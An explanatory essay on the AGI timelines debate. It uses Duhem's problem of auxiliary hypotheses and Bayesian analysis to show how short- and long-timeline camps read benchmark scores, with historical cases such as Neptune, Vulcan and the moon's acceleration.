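# Auxiliary hypotheses in the AGI timelines debate

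## The two camps and what they assume when they read a test result

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do roughly the full range of cognitive work people can do. The AGI timelines debate is about when somebody will build one. Definitions vary. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, *Why there’s so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*). Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term more loosely, for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence across a range of tasks.

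Much of the evidence in the debate comes from testing newly released models on sets of problems. The two camps seldom dispute the score, but they disagree about what it implies for AGI. That depends on further assumptions, such as that the model had not seen the questions beforehand, or that the problems require general ability rather than a narrow skill. Philosophers of science call such an assumption an auxiliary hypothesis, or auxiliary (written *a* in formulas). The belief that a camp defends with its auxiliaries is its core claim (*h*).

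### What each camp believes

The short-timeline camp expects AGI within a few years, mostly because its members expect AI to take over AI research first. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the view in three steps. First, AI systems will soon automate most of the work of building better AI systems, which will speed up progress dramatically. Second, this will quickly lead to systems far more capable than any human at almost every cognitive task. Third, those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive.

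The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has attached dates to the first two steps. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Elon Musk has gone further and predicted AI that does anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, compares this forecast to a similar one from 2024 that failed. Others in the camp are more cautious. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher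 in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also warns that people who compare timelines are often talking about different events, such as the first system with a given ability, its first large effect on the physical world, or the point after which human decisions no longer matter.

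The long-timeline camp, the more mixed of the two, expects AGI in decades, or only after new methods. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun, who left Meta to found a start-up, regards large language models (systems trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT) as a dead end. His start-up instead builds "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. In *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports his estimate that nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens (word-sized units) of about three bytes each, or about 100 terabytes. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about two megabytes a second through the optic nerve, which also comes to about 100 terabytes. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce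 human-level AI. His comparison doesn't account for how much a learner can extract from each byte, and it doesn't cover models that also learn from images or simulated environments.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, hold a different long-timeline view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming a new kind of agent. Their view allows for powerful AI. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan predicted that even automating 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs would not cause a sudden break. He argues that AI will take over whatever people understand well enough to specify as a task, and that humans will keep the work between tasks, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

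The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* describes an older debate between two researchers at the research group Epoch AI. Ege Erdil expected AI to transform the economy in 30 to 35 years or more, and Matthew Barnett expected it in 10 to 15. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, "long" once meant no sign of AGI for 30 years, but many staunch defenders of long timelines now say 10 or 20. A forecast that would have counted as short a few years ago may therefore count as long today. Fisher and Severini divide the field by expected effect on society rather than by date, into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They trace much of the disagreement to non-technical assumptions, including how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict and whether technological progress keeps its pace over the long run.

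### What a score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. A score describes a model in a particular set-up at a particular cost. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in interactive environments without telling it the rules or the goal. The run cost $26,000 and used the organisers' "Standard harness", which let the model carry forward notes it chose. A harness, more often called a scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. Much of the cost of such a run is for test-time compute, which is computation used while answering, such as for long reasoning or many attempts, rather than in training. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost per task against score, on the view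 that intelligence includes solving problems efficiently.

A second measure that comes up throughout the debate is the "time horizon" reported by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with 50% probability, measured by how long the task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

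Results from 2024, and many from 2025, no longer describe the best systems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning competition score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of visual puzzles, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a special set-up. According to Williams, METR's time horizon has doubled about every three to four months since 2024. In 2026 AI systems also found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software and solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved a second, the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The same month METR estimated, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before,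 though the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's newest tests show that AI systems still lag behind on work that calls for judgment.

A benchmark score measures performance today on a few hundred tasks, while "AGI by 2028" is a prediction about the whole range of cognitive work. Inferring an AGI date from a score, or a score from a date, therefore requires further assumptions.

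### From a core claim to an expected score

The AI Futures Project has published more of these steps than most. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave forecasts for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A simplified chain using Daniel Kokotajlo's median figures runs as follows.

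1. Core claim: AGI is a few years away, and an Automated Coder, a stage on the way to it, will arrive around mid-2028.
2. Auxiliary: an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one year at 80% reliability.
3. Auxiliary: the horizon doubles every four months until then.
4. Auxiliary: METR's tasks resemble the engineering done inside an AI company, and METR's set-up brings out what a model can do.
5. Expected score: a definite time horizon for any date before mid-2028.

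If *T* is the date of arrival, *R* the required horizon and *d* the doubling time, the expected horizon at an earlier date *t* is

H(t) = R / 2^((T − t)/d).

Take a year as 2,000 working hours. At the end of 2026, eighteen months before the Automated Coder is due, the horizon should be 2,000 / 2^4.5, or about 88 hours. Before April Kokotajlo's required horizon was three years, and that figure would raise the expected score to about 265 hours. His earlier doubling time of five and a half months, with the one-year requirement, would give about 207. The date is the same in all three cases. (The project's own model is more elaborate and allows for growth faster than exponential, so these sums are only an illustration.)

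The two revisions were not equally well supported. METR's newer data favoured a faster doubling time, whereas Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one because a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. By August the group itself considered it unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, and even whether any finite one does (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

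The third step can also run forwards from the present. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, started from the best model's 50% horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the trend had sped up, and set her 80th percentile at 40 hours, which matched a doubling every four months. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But METR's 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. The interval stretched from roughly the previous model's horizon to well past Cotra's 80th percentile for the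 end of the year, so even the measured score needed an auxiliary hypothesis before it could count for or against a trend.

Long-timeline writers have published fewer numbers, and readers have to piece together their assumptions. The psychologist Gary Marcus states most of them in his comments on the Riemann proof.

1. Core claim: current methods will not produce AGI in the next few years.
2. Auxiliary: current training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding.
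3. Auxiliary: ability gained there carries over poorly to work without such a check.
4. Auxiliary: the test in question contains work of that second kind, and the testers gave the models a fair chance at it.
5. Expected score: high in mathematics and coding, below human level on tasks that need judgment.

METR's update of November 2026 had a similar result. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added more open-ended tasks to the suite. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These details come from Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which also quotes Kapoor as unsurprised. The result supports the third link over the assumption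 that coding skill spreads quickly to everything else. It is much weaker evidence for the core claim. Someone who expects a superhuman researcher late in 2027 can accept that models lacked judgment in November 2026, and the long-timeline chain includes no figure for how far below people the models should fall, or for how long.

A chain of this sort is hard to write for Narayanan's view, because the view is compatible with a score of 100% on every task. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) even caution readers who came to their side because GPT-5 was disappointing that they may have misunderstood the thesis. The tests of the thesis lie outside benchmarks. One is whether software gets better for its users once AI writes nearly all the code.

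### The standing auxiliaries

Five auxiliaries recur whenever a score surprises somebody.

| Auxiliary | What it asserts | Usual user and purpose | How the other camp can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data held test items or close copies | Long camp, to explain a high score | A drop on a fresh test only shows that the old scores were inflated, not that progress has stalled |
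| Construct validity | The test measures something narrower than the ability in its name | Long camp, to explain a high score | A low score reflects odd tasks or a strict format, not a missing ability |
| Heavy test-time compute | The model got its score through very long reasoning or very many attempts | Long camp, to explain a high score | A low score reflects too small a budget |
| Scaffolding | The software around the model made the difference | Either camp: good software explains a high score, poor software a low one | The same assumption, turned round |
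| Elicitation gap | The model would score higher in the best available set-up | Short camp, to explain a low score | A high score that needs expert tuning will not carry over to ordinary use |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with what Faisal calls a provider adapter. A long-timeline reader can credit the adapter with part of the achievement, while a short-timeline reader can reply that the model had the ability all along and that plainer set-ups had hidden it. The score fits either account, depending on what the reader assumes about the adapter. Only further runs, with the adapter's parts removed one at a time, could distinguish between them.

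Marcus's reading of the Riemann proof combines scaffolding with construct validity. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but attributes much of it to months of guidance from Alpöge, to Lean (a system that checks proofs by computer) and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formalised mathematics. Few other fields have anything similar, so he doubts that the success will spread. Part of this explanation predates the proof. Marcus points to his 2024 prediction that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other domains. He could only add the part about Alpöge's guidance afterwards. It may still be true, and anyone can test it by giving a model a comparable problem without a mathematician to guide it.

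The short-timeline camp has also had to repair its model, recently because progress was faster than the model predicted. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. In their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, they had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that large by November. They became more confident that AGI is near and began to look for the parameter or modelling choice that had been wrong.

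It would be a mistake to ban such adjustments, because test items do leak into training data and testers do set models up badly. A ban would exclude these true explanations along with the convenient ones. Some doubts also reasonably remain after every new score. Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast that covers AI forecasting, counts the gap between clean, well-defined work and messy real work among the four biggest unresolved questions about AGI timelines. But a failed prediction refutes only the combination of the core claim and its auxiliaries (the Duhem–Quine problem), so people who hold that combination can choose which part to give up. When is it reasonable to give up an auxiliary, and when does doing so only protect a belief?

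## Why a failed prediction refutes only a bundle of assumptions

Around 1900, the French physicist Pierre Duhem asked in *Physical Theory and Experiment* what an experimenter learns when a result contradicts a prediction. His answer explains why two people can blame different assumptions for the same failed prediction without either making a logical mistake. The argument has four steps, where *h* is the core claim, *a* is the auxiliaries and *e* is the unexpected result.

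1. By itself, *h* implies nothing about the result. Physicists need *a* to derive a prediction from it.
2. Together, *h* and *a* imply that *e* will not occur.
3. *e* occurs.
4. Therefore *h* is false, or *a* is false, or both are.

In symbols, (h ∧ a) → ¬e and e together give ¬(h ∧ a), which is equivalent to ¬h ∨ ¬a. The hypothesis *h*, the auxiliary *a*, or both must be false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. In practice *a* is a list of assumptions, and if it contains *n* of them, any of *n* + 1 claims could be false.

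In one of Duhem's examples, F. E. Neumann assumed that the vibrations of polarised light run parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if so, two beams meeting at a certain angle should produce alternate dark and light bands. He set up the beams, saw no bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that anyone who tied brightness to average potential energy instead could accept Wiener's result and keep Neumann's hypothesis.

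Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the cause of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a broken watch apart and examine each wheel. People who test AI are sometimes closer to the watchmaker, because they can rerun a model on new questions, or without its scaffold, while keeping the rest of the set-up the same. But each rerun relies on its own assumptions, such as that the new questions are as hard as the old ones.

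### Three claims of different strength

Duhem claimed much less than the common name "Duhem–Quine thesis" suggests. He was writing about physics, where nobody can read an instrument without relying on theory. He thought physiology was simpler, because a physiologist can cut a nerve root and see whether the limb still moves. Ariew (1984), in *The Duhem Thesis*, points out that this makes Duhem's thesis an empirical claim about one kind of science, so evidence could overturn it. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, finds exceptions even within physics. Kepler's first law says planets move in ellipses, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it.

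The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine went much further in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). He argued that someone willing to change enough other beliefs can hold any statement "true come what may", by pleading hallucination or even amending the laws of logic. On this view, an observation tests the whole of science at once. Gillies considers that an exaggeration, because the astronomers who calculated the orbit of Uranus relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. Quine didn't recommend such drastic changes, and observed that people naturally change their beliefs as little as possible.

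A still stronger claim is that blaming any one assumption is as reasonable as blaming any other. In *Demystifying Underdetermination*, Laudan attributes a view close to this to the philosophers Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend. On his reading, they held that successful theories differ from unsuccessful ones only in the talents and resources of their advocates.

Even if a person can keep a belief without contradiction after a failed prediction, as Duhem argued, keeping it may still be unreasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Laudan replied that scientists have principles of good reasoning beyond deductive logic, and that nobody has shown that saving a belief in this way is always rationally defensible. The entry adds, on Quine's behalf, that those principles are also beliefs that people can revise. That answer is of little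 use in the timelines debate, since both camps accept the same ordinary standards of evidence. They disagree about matters that researchers can investigate, such as whether test questions leaked.

### Whether a replacement exists

To save *h* after *e* has occurred, a person has to replace *a* with another auxiliary *a′* that accounts for *e* when joined to *h*. In *The duhemian argument*, first published in 1960, Grünbaum (1976) objected that nobody can guarantee in advance that a suitable *a′* exists. A trivial one is always available, because the assumption "if *h* is true, then *e* occurs" yields *e* when joined to *h*, but it explains nothing. Anyone who wants a substantial replacement has to find one case by case. Quine later conceded much of this. In a letter to Grünbaum, which Ariew quotes, he called the thesis as he had used it "probably trivial".

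Ariew argues that the objection doesn't apply to Duhem, who said only that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is wrong. That is mostly right, but in at least one case Duhem was confident that a replacement existed. He thought physicists could have built a particle theory of light that agreed with the experiment usually taken to refute it, if they had thought it worthwhile.

Grünbaum's point limits what the long-timeline camp can say about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Training-data contamination cannot explain the proof, because no earlier proof existed. Marcus therefore had to appeal to the help the model received, which may turn out not to account for the success.

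### Duhem's appeal to good sense

Duhem did not think the choice of which assumption to blame was arbitrary. He imagined two physicists facing the same failed prediction. One keeps the fundamental hypotheses and adds corrections and sources of error, while the other changes a fundamental hypothesis. If both end up in agreement with experiment, neither can accuse the other of bad logic. We may still judge that the second physicist changed the hypothesis too hastily, or that the first kept repairing a theory that should have been abandoned. Duhem called the faculty behind such judgments "good sense".

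Duhem's main example is a long dispute about light. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the theory that light consists of particles and kept adding corrections and extra hypotheses, while Augustin Fresnel produced new experiments in favour of waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Biot gave up when Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem thought Biot could logically have held out, since the prediction also depended on assumptions about how matter acts on the particles, but that doing so would have shown a lack of good sense. Foucault's result counted against the particle theorists' bundle of assumptions, but it did not establish the wave theorists' bundle, which included the belief that light was a vibration in a mechanical medium. James Clerk Maxwell later showed that light could be an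 electrical disturbance, which neither side had considered.

Critics usually object that good sense is not a rule. Duhem admitted that it is vague and that in a long quarrel each camp claims to have it. He advised scientists to judge impartially, because vanity makes them lenient towards their own systems and severe towards other people's. Gillies agrees that scientists need good sense but regards it as a problem for further analysis, not a solution. Duhem's own record supports Gillies. Duhem had warned that physicists might one day have to abandon their most secure principles, yet in 1915 he dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as an aberration of the German mind. A forecaster who appeals to good sense to blame the benchmark gives a reason that an opponent could also give for blaming the forecast.

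### Neptune and Vulcan

The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice proposed an unknown planet to explain why a known one was off its calculated path, and he was right only once. In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting from its calculated path. The calculation combined Newton's law of gravitation (*h*) with a list of the bodies that pull on Uranus (part of *a*), and some astronomers had begun to doubt the law. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier proceeded. He would consider changing the law only after ruling out every other cause. He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn and reworked the old observations, which reduced the discrepancy but did not remove it. He then rejected a resisting ether, a large moon and a passing comet, which left an unknown planet. He published its predicted position on 31 August 1846, and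 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune on 23 September, 52 arcminutes (less than one degree) from that position.

Le Verrier's repair was only roughly correct, because he overestimated the planet's mass by about a factor of two and also overestimated its distance from the Sun. These errors largely cancelled out in its calculated pull on Uranus, so he still got the direction right. John Couch Adams had independently reached a similar result in England.

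In 1859 Le Verrier reported a discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury. Its perihelion, the point closest to the Sun, moves slowly round the Sun. The pull of the other planets accounted for about 527 arcseconds of this movement per century, but Le Verrier had to add another 38 to fit the recorded times of Mercury's crossings of the Sun's disc since 1697. He considered making Venus a tenth heavier, but that would have changed the tilt of the Earth's axis by more than the observations allowed. So he again proposed unseen matter, either a planet inside Mercury's orbit or a swarm of smaller bodies. An amateur astronomer, Edmond Lescarbault, soon reported seeing a planet cross the Sun. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him closely and presented the observation to the Academy of Sciences. He called the planet Vulcan and searched for it for years. According to *How to never be wrong* (Gershman,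 2018), he died convinced that it existed.

There was no such planet. The fault lay in Newton's law, which Einstein replaced in 1915 with general relativity. Gillies reports that the new theory gave an extra movement of 42.89 arcseconds per century, and that the astronomer Simon Newcomb had put the observed figure at 41.24, give or take 2.09.

| | Uranus | Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| Core claim | Newton's law of gravitation | Newton's law of gravitation |
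| Repair | An unseen planet beyond Uranus | An unseen planet or smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit |
| What observers found | Neptune, less than a degree from the predicted place | No confirmed planet |
| Where the error lay | In the list of planets | In the law |

Le Verrier's two repairs had the same form. He was careful both times, and after Neptune he had good reason to try the same method again, so astronomers had to look for the planets to learn which repair was sound. Changing the core claim was no safer as a policy. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* lists several changes to the law of gravitation that physicists considered for Mercury before Einstein's theory explained the anomaly in its orbit. The discovery of Neptune vindicated Le Verrier's auxiliary hypothesis, but it did not show that Newton's theory was true.

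Vulcan's existence can still be defended. *And if Vulcan was a primordial black hole of planetary-mass* (2025) suggests that astronomers never saw Vulcan because it is a small black hole. But such an object would also pull on Venus, Earth and Mars, and the calculated effects differ from those of general relativity by at least a factor of two. The author still does not rule Vulcan out and calls for long-term observations. Le Verrier had rejected a heavier Venus on similar grounds, because changing an assumption to explain one planet's orbit has consequences for other planets that astronomers can check. Lakatos later proposed judging a whole series of such changes by whether it successfully predicts new facts.

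### The same argument for AI scores

Two hypothetical results show how the argument applies to AGI timelines. Suppose first that a model outscores people on a test of judgment. Someone who expects long timelines had predicted a low score, assuming that current methods will not produce AGI soon (*h*), that the test requires general judgment, and that the model had not seen the questions. At least one of these assumptions now seems wrong. The person can give up *h*, or say that the questions leaked or that the test measures something narrower than general judgment.

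Suppose that at the end of 2026 the best model's time horizon at 80% reliability is only 20 hours, rather than the roughly 88 hours that Kokotajlo's figures implied. Somebody who shares his forecast can give up the early date (*h*), the four-month doubling time, or the assumption that the testers brought out everything the model could do. Blaming the testers resembles Le Verrier's repair because it proposes something unseen, a hidden ability. Somebody then has to look for that ability, as astronomers looked for the planets, for instance by running the same model in a better set-up.

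Duhem's argument fits timeline claims only loosely, however, because they seldom forbid a result and usually just make it improbable. In step 2, the probability of *e*, given *h* and *a*, is then perhaps 5% instead of zero, so *h* and *a* may both be true even if *e* occurs. Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026, for example, left a one-in-five chance of a time horizon above 40 hours, so a horizon of 50 hours would not contradict it. An improbable result is also, by itself, a poor reason to reject a claim. Any particular ticket is very unlikely to win a fair lottery, but its winning doesn't show that the draw was rigged. Whether to reject the claim also depends on how probable rival explanations make the same result, and Bayes' rule quantifies that comparison.

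Auxiliaries can also be partly true. Dethier's *How to do things with theory* argues that scientists often use them as tools that need to be reliable enough for the job, not as premises that have to be true. To test Newton's account of gravity against a rival, experimenters measured gravity at different places with pendulums, using the formula *a* = 4π²*l*/*T*², where *a* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* the pendulum's length and *T* its period. The formula is strictly false because it ignores the width of the swing, but the error is negligible for small swings. Similarly, a benchmark may be good enough even if some of its questions leaked. If 2% of them leaked, and the leak helped only with those, it can have raised a score by at most two percentage points, so it cannot explain a rise from 30% to 90%.

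A replacement auxiliary may be as vague as the original prediction. The suspicion that some questions leaked is compatible with a score of 60% or 95%, so it makes neither very probable. Gershman's analysis implies that a core claim best withstands an unwelcome result when the replacement auxiliary makes that result nearly certain. A vague suspicion of leakage therefore protects the claim less than a measured leak large enough to explain the whole gain.

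## How Bayes' rule divides blame between a core claim and an auxiliary

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a probability after new evidence. The prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before a result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the result if the claim is true. For any claim *X* and result *e*,

P(X | e) = P(e | X) × P(X) / P(e),

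where the vertical bar means "given". A claim gains probability if it made the result more likely than the result was overall, and loses probability if it made it less likely. After a failed prediction, Duhem's logic leaves the blame open, whereas Bayes' rule gives *h* and *a* each a new probability.

### The calculation

The standard solution takes four steps.

1. List the four combinations of *h* and *a*: both true, only *h* true, only *a* true, neither true. If the two are independent, so that learning about one would not change the probability of the other, the prior of each combination is a simple product. The prior of "*h* without *a*", for example, is P(h) × (1 − P(a)).
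2. Strike out "*h* and *a*", because together they ruled out the result.
3. Multiply the prior of each remaining combination by its likelihood.
4. Divide each product by the sum of the three, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

The posterior of *h* equals the posterior of "*h* without *a*", the only surviving combination in which *h* is true. Likewise, the posterior of *a* equals that of "*a* without *h*". After the result, the two claims compete because they can no longer both be true, even if they were unrelated before.

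### The moon's acceleration

The best-known application concerns the moon. Ancient eclipse records suggested that it was very slowly speeding up. In 1786 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived the whole effect from Newton's theory, but in 1854 John Couch Adams found a mistake in the calculation. Once corrected, it accounted for only about half of the effect. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up the hidden assumption that nothing slows the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Tides slow the rotation and lengthen the days, so the moon appears to speed up when astronomers time it by the Earth's rotation.

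Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, argues that this response was rational rather than dogmatic. He estimates that a typical astronomer of the time would have given the relevant part of Newton's theory (*h*) a probability of 0.9 and the assumption about the Earth's rotation (*a*) a probability of 0.6. If *a* is false, some poorly understood influence is disturbing the measurements, and the observed figure is about equally likely whether or not *h* is true. If *a* is true and *h* is false, a rival theory of gravity has to produce the acceleration by itself. Most of the serious rivals could not, and others, in which gravity takes time to travel, gave far too large an effect. Dorling therefore assigns only 1/50 of the rivals' total probability to theories that would yield the result.

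| Combination | Prior | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* and *a* | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *h* without *a* | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.897 |
| *a* without *h* | 0.06 | 1/50 | 0.0012 | 0.003 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.100 |

The probability of Newton's theory falls from 0.9 to about 0.897, while that of the auxiliary falls from 0.6 to about 0.003. The table gives relative likelihoods because only their ratios matter. Dorling originally multiplied all three by 1/20, for the chance of matching the observed figure to within about 10%, but that factor cancels out.

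A successful prediction can raise confidence in a core claim far more than a failed one lowers it. The thesis chapter *The Duhem Problem* reports Dorling's 1979 calculation for the case in which Laplace had been right. The probability of Newton's theory would have risen to 0.996 and that of the auxiliary to 0.964. The chance that the theory was wrong would have dropped from 1 in 10 to about 4 in 1,000, whereas the actual failure hardly changed it. A precise prediction is unlikely to come true by luck, so its success is strong evidence. Predicting only that a model will score somewhere below human level provides much weaker evidence when it comes true.

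### How much depends on the rivals

Newton's theory started out more probable than the auxiliary. To check whether this was why it lost so little probability, Dorling repeated the calculation with other priors and kept the 1/50.

| Prior of *h* | Prior of *a* | Posterior of *h* | Posterior of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.897 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.165 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.067 |

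In the last two rows, the auxiliary starts out more probable than the core claim but still takes most of the blame. Dorling concludes that the priors matter far less than how well the alternatives to each claim predicted the result. Newton's theory was safe because nearly all its rivals had the same difficulty with the moon.

His formula is easier to read in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.9 is odds of 9. Let *r* be the likelihood of the result when only *a* is true, divided by its likelihood when *a* is false (which Dorling takes to be the same with or without *h*). Then

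new odds on h = old odds on h / (1 + r × old odds on a),

new odds on a = old odds on a × r × (1 − P(h)).

For the moon, *r* is 1/50 and the odds on *a* are 1.5, so the odds on Newton's theory fall by only 3%. The drop in the second row of the table is larger than it looks, because a fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.75 cuts the odds on the theory from 9 to about 3.

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, goes through the same arithmetic and objects that a scientist who swapped all of *h*'s figures with *a*'s would blame Newton's theory instead. Swapping the priors alone would not be enough, as Dorling's third row shows. The scientist would also have to think that the result was easy to explain without Newton's theory and hard to explain with it.

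Claims that survive this calculation may still be false. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout proposed that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, but chemists measured chlorine at 35.83 instead of 36. *The Duhem Problem* includes figures from the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach, who gave Prout's hypothesis a prior probability of 0.9 and the accuracy of the measurements a prior of 0.6. The chlorine result lowered the probability of the hypothesis only slightly, to 0.878, but lowered that of the accuracy assumption to 0.073. So Prout's supporters could reasonably blame the measurements, although the hypothesis was wrong.

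### Two forecasters and one high score

In an invented example, let *h* be "current methods will not reach AGI within ten years" and *a* be "a high score on this test requires general ability". The result *e* is a high score by a model built with current methods. Ruth, who has long timelines, gives *h* a probability of 0.9, and Omar, who has short timelines, gives it 0.3. Both assign 0.6 to *a* and treat it as independent of *h*. They also agree that *e* rules out *h* and *a* both being true, and that *e* had a probability of 0.5 in each of the other three cases.

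| Combination | Ruth before | Ruth after | Omar before | Omar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* and *a* | 0.54 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| *h* without *a* | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| *a* without *h* | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Ruth's probability for *h* falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and Omar's from 0.3 to 0.15. Both started with a probability of 0.6 for *a*, but Ruth's falls to 0.13 and Omar's only to 0.51. They now disagree about the test even though they saw the same score and used the same likelihoods. Ruth gave "*a* without *h*" a very low probability from the start, so once the score has ruled out "*h* and *a*", she has hardly any reason left to trust the test.

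As Gershman stresses, a strong prior can protect a belief in this way without any motivated reasoning, though somebody who met Ruth only afterwards might suspect her of criticizing the test to protect her timeline. Bayes' rule also requires her to become less confident in *h*. In this example *r* is 1 and the odds on *a* are 1.5, so both forecasters have to multiply their odds on *h* by 0.4. If Ruth blames the test and leaves *h* at 0.9, she has broken the rule, unless she has separate evidence that the test is poor.

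A second high score with the same likelihoods doesn't change the probability of the core claim or the auxiliary, because it was equally probable in all three surviving cases. A long run of high scores on similar tests could therefore leave the two probabilities as far apart as they were after the first score.

Evidence about *a* itself would change how probable they think *h* is. If they learned for certain that a narrow trick is enough for a high score, the probability of *h* would return to 0.9 for Ruth and 0.3 for Omar, because the score would then be no evidence about AGI. If they learned for certain that a high score requires general ability, both would have to reject *h*. Ruth and Omar can agree on all of this in advance, so they can also agree on which investigation is worth funding.

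More realistically, "*h* and *a*" might give the high score a probability of 0.05 instead of zero. Ruth then ends with *h* at 0.81 and *a* at 0.22, and Omar with *h* at 0.16 and *a* at 0.52. They disagree a little less about the test. A second high score would now have some effect, because it would further lower the probability of the combination, which the first score left small but above zero.

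### Newton's position and Marx's

Suppose Ruth and Omar had both been nearly sure of the test and given *a* a prior of 0.95. The same high score then reduces the probability of *h* to 0.31 for Ruth and 0.02 for Omar. After that score, *h* can be true only if *a* is false, and they thought there was only a 5% chance of that, so they can't put most of the blame on *a*.

In the next case, the probability of *a* is 0.6 again, but people who reject *h* give a high score a probability of 0.9 when *a* holds, because they expect general ability soon. The other likelihoods stay at 0.5. Ruth's probability for *h* falls to 0.71 and Omar's to 0.10, somewhat lower than before, because a high score is now more likely if *h* is false.

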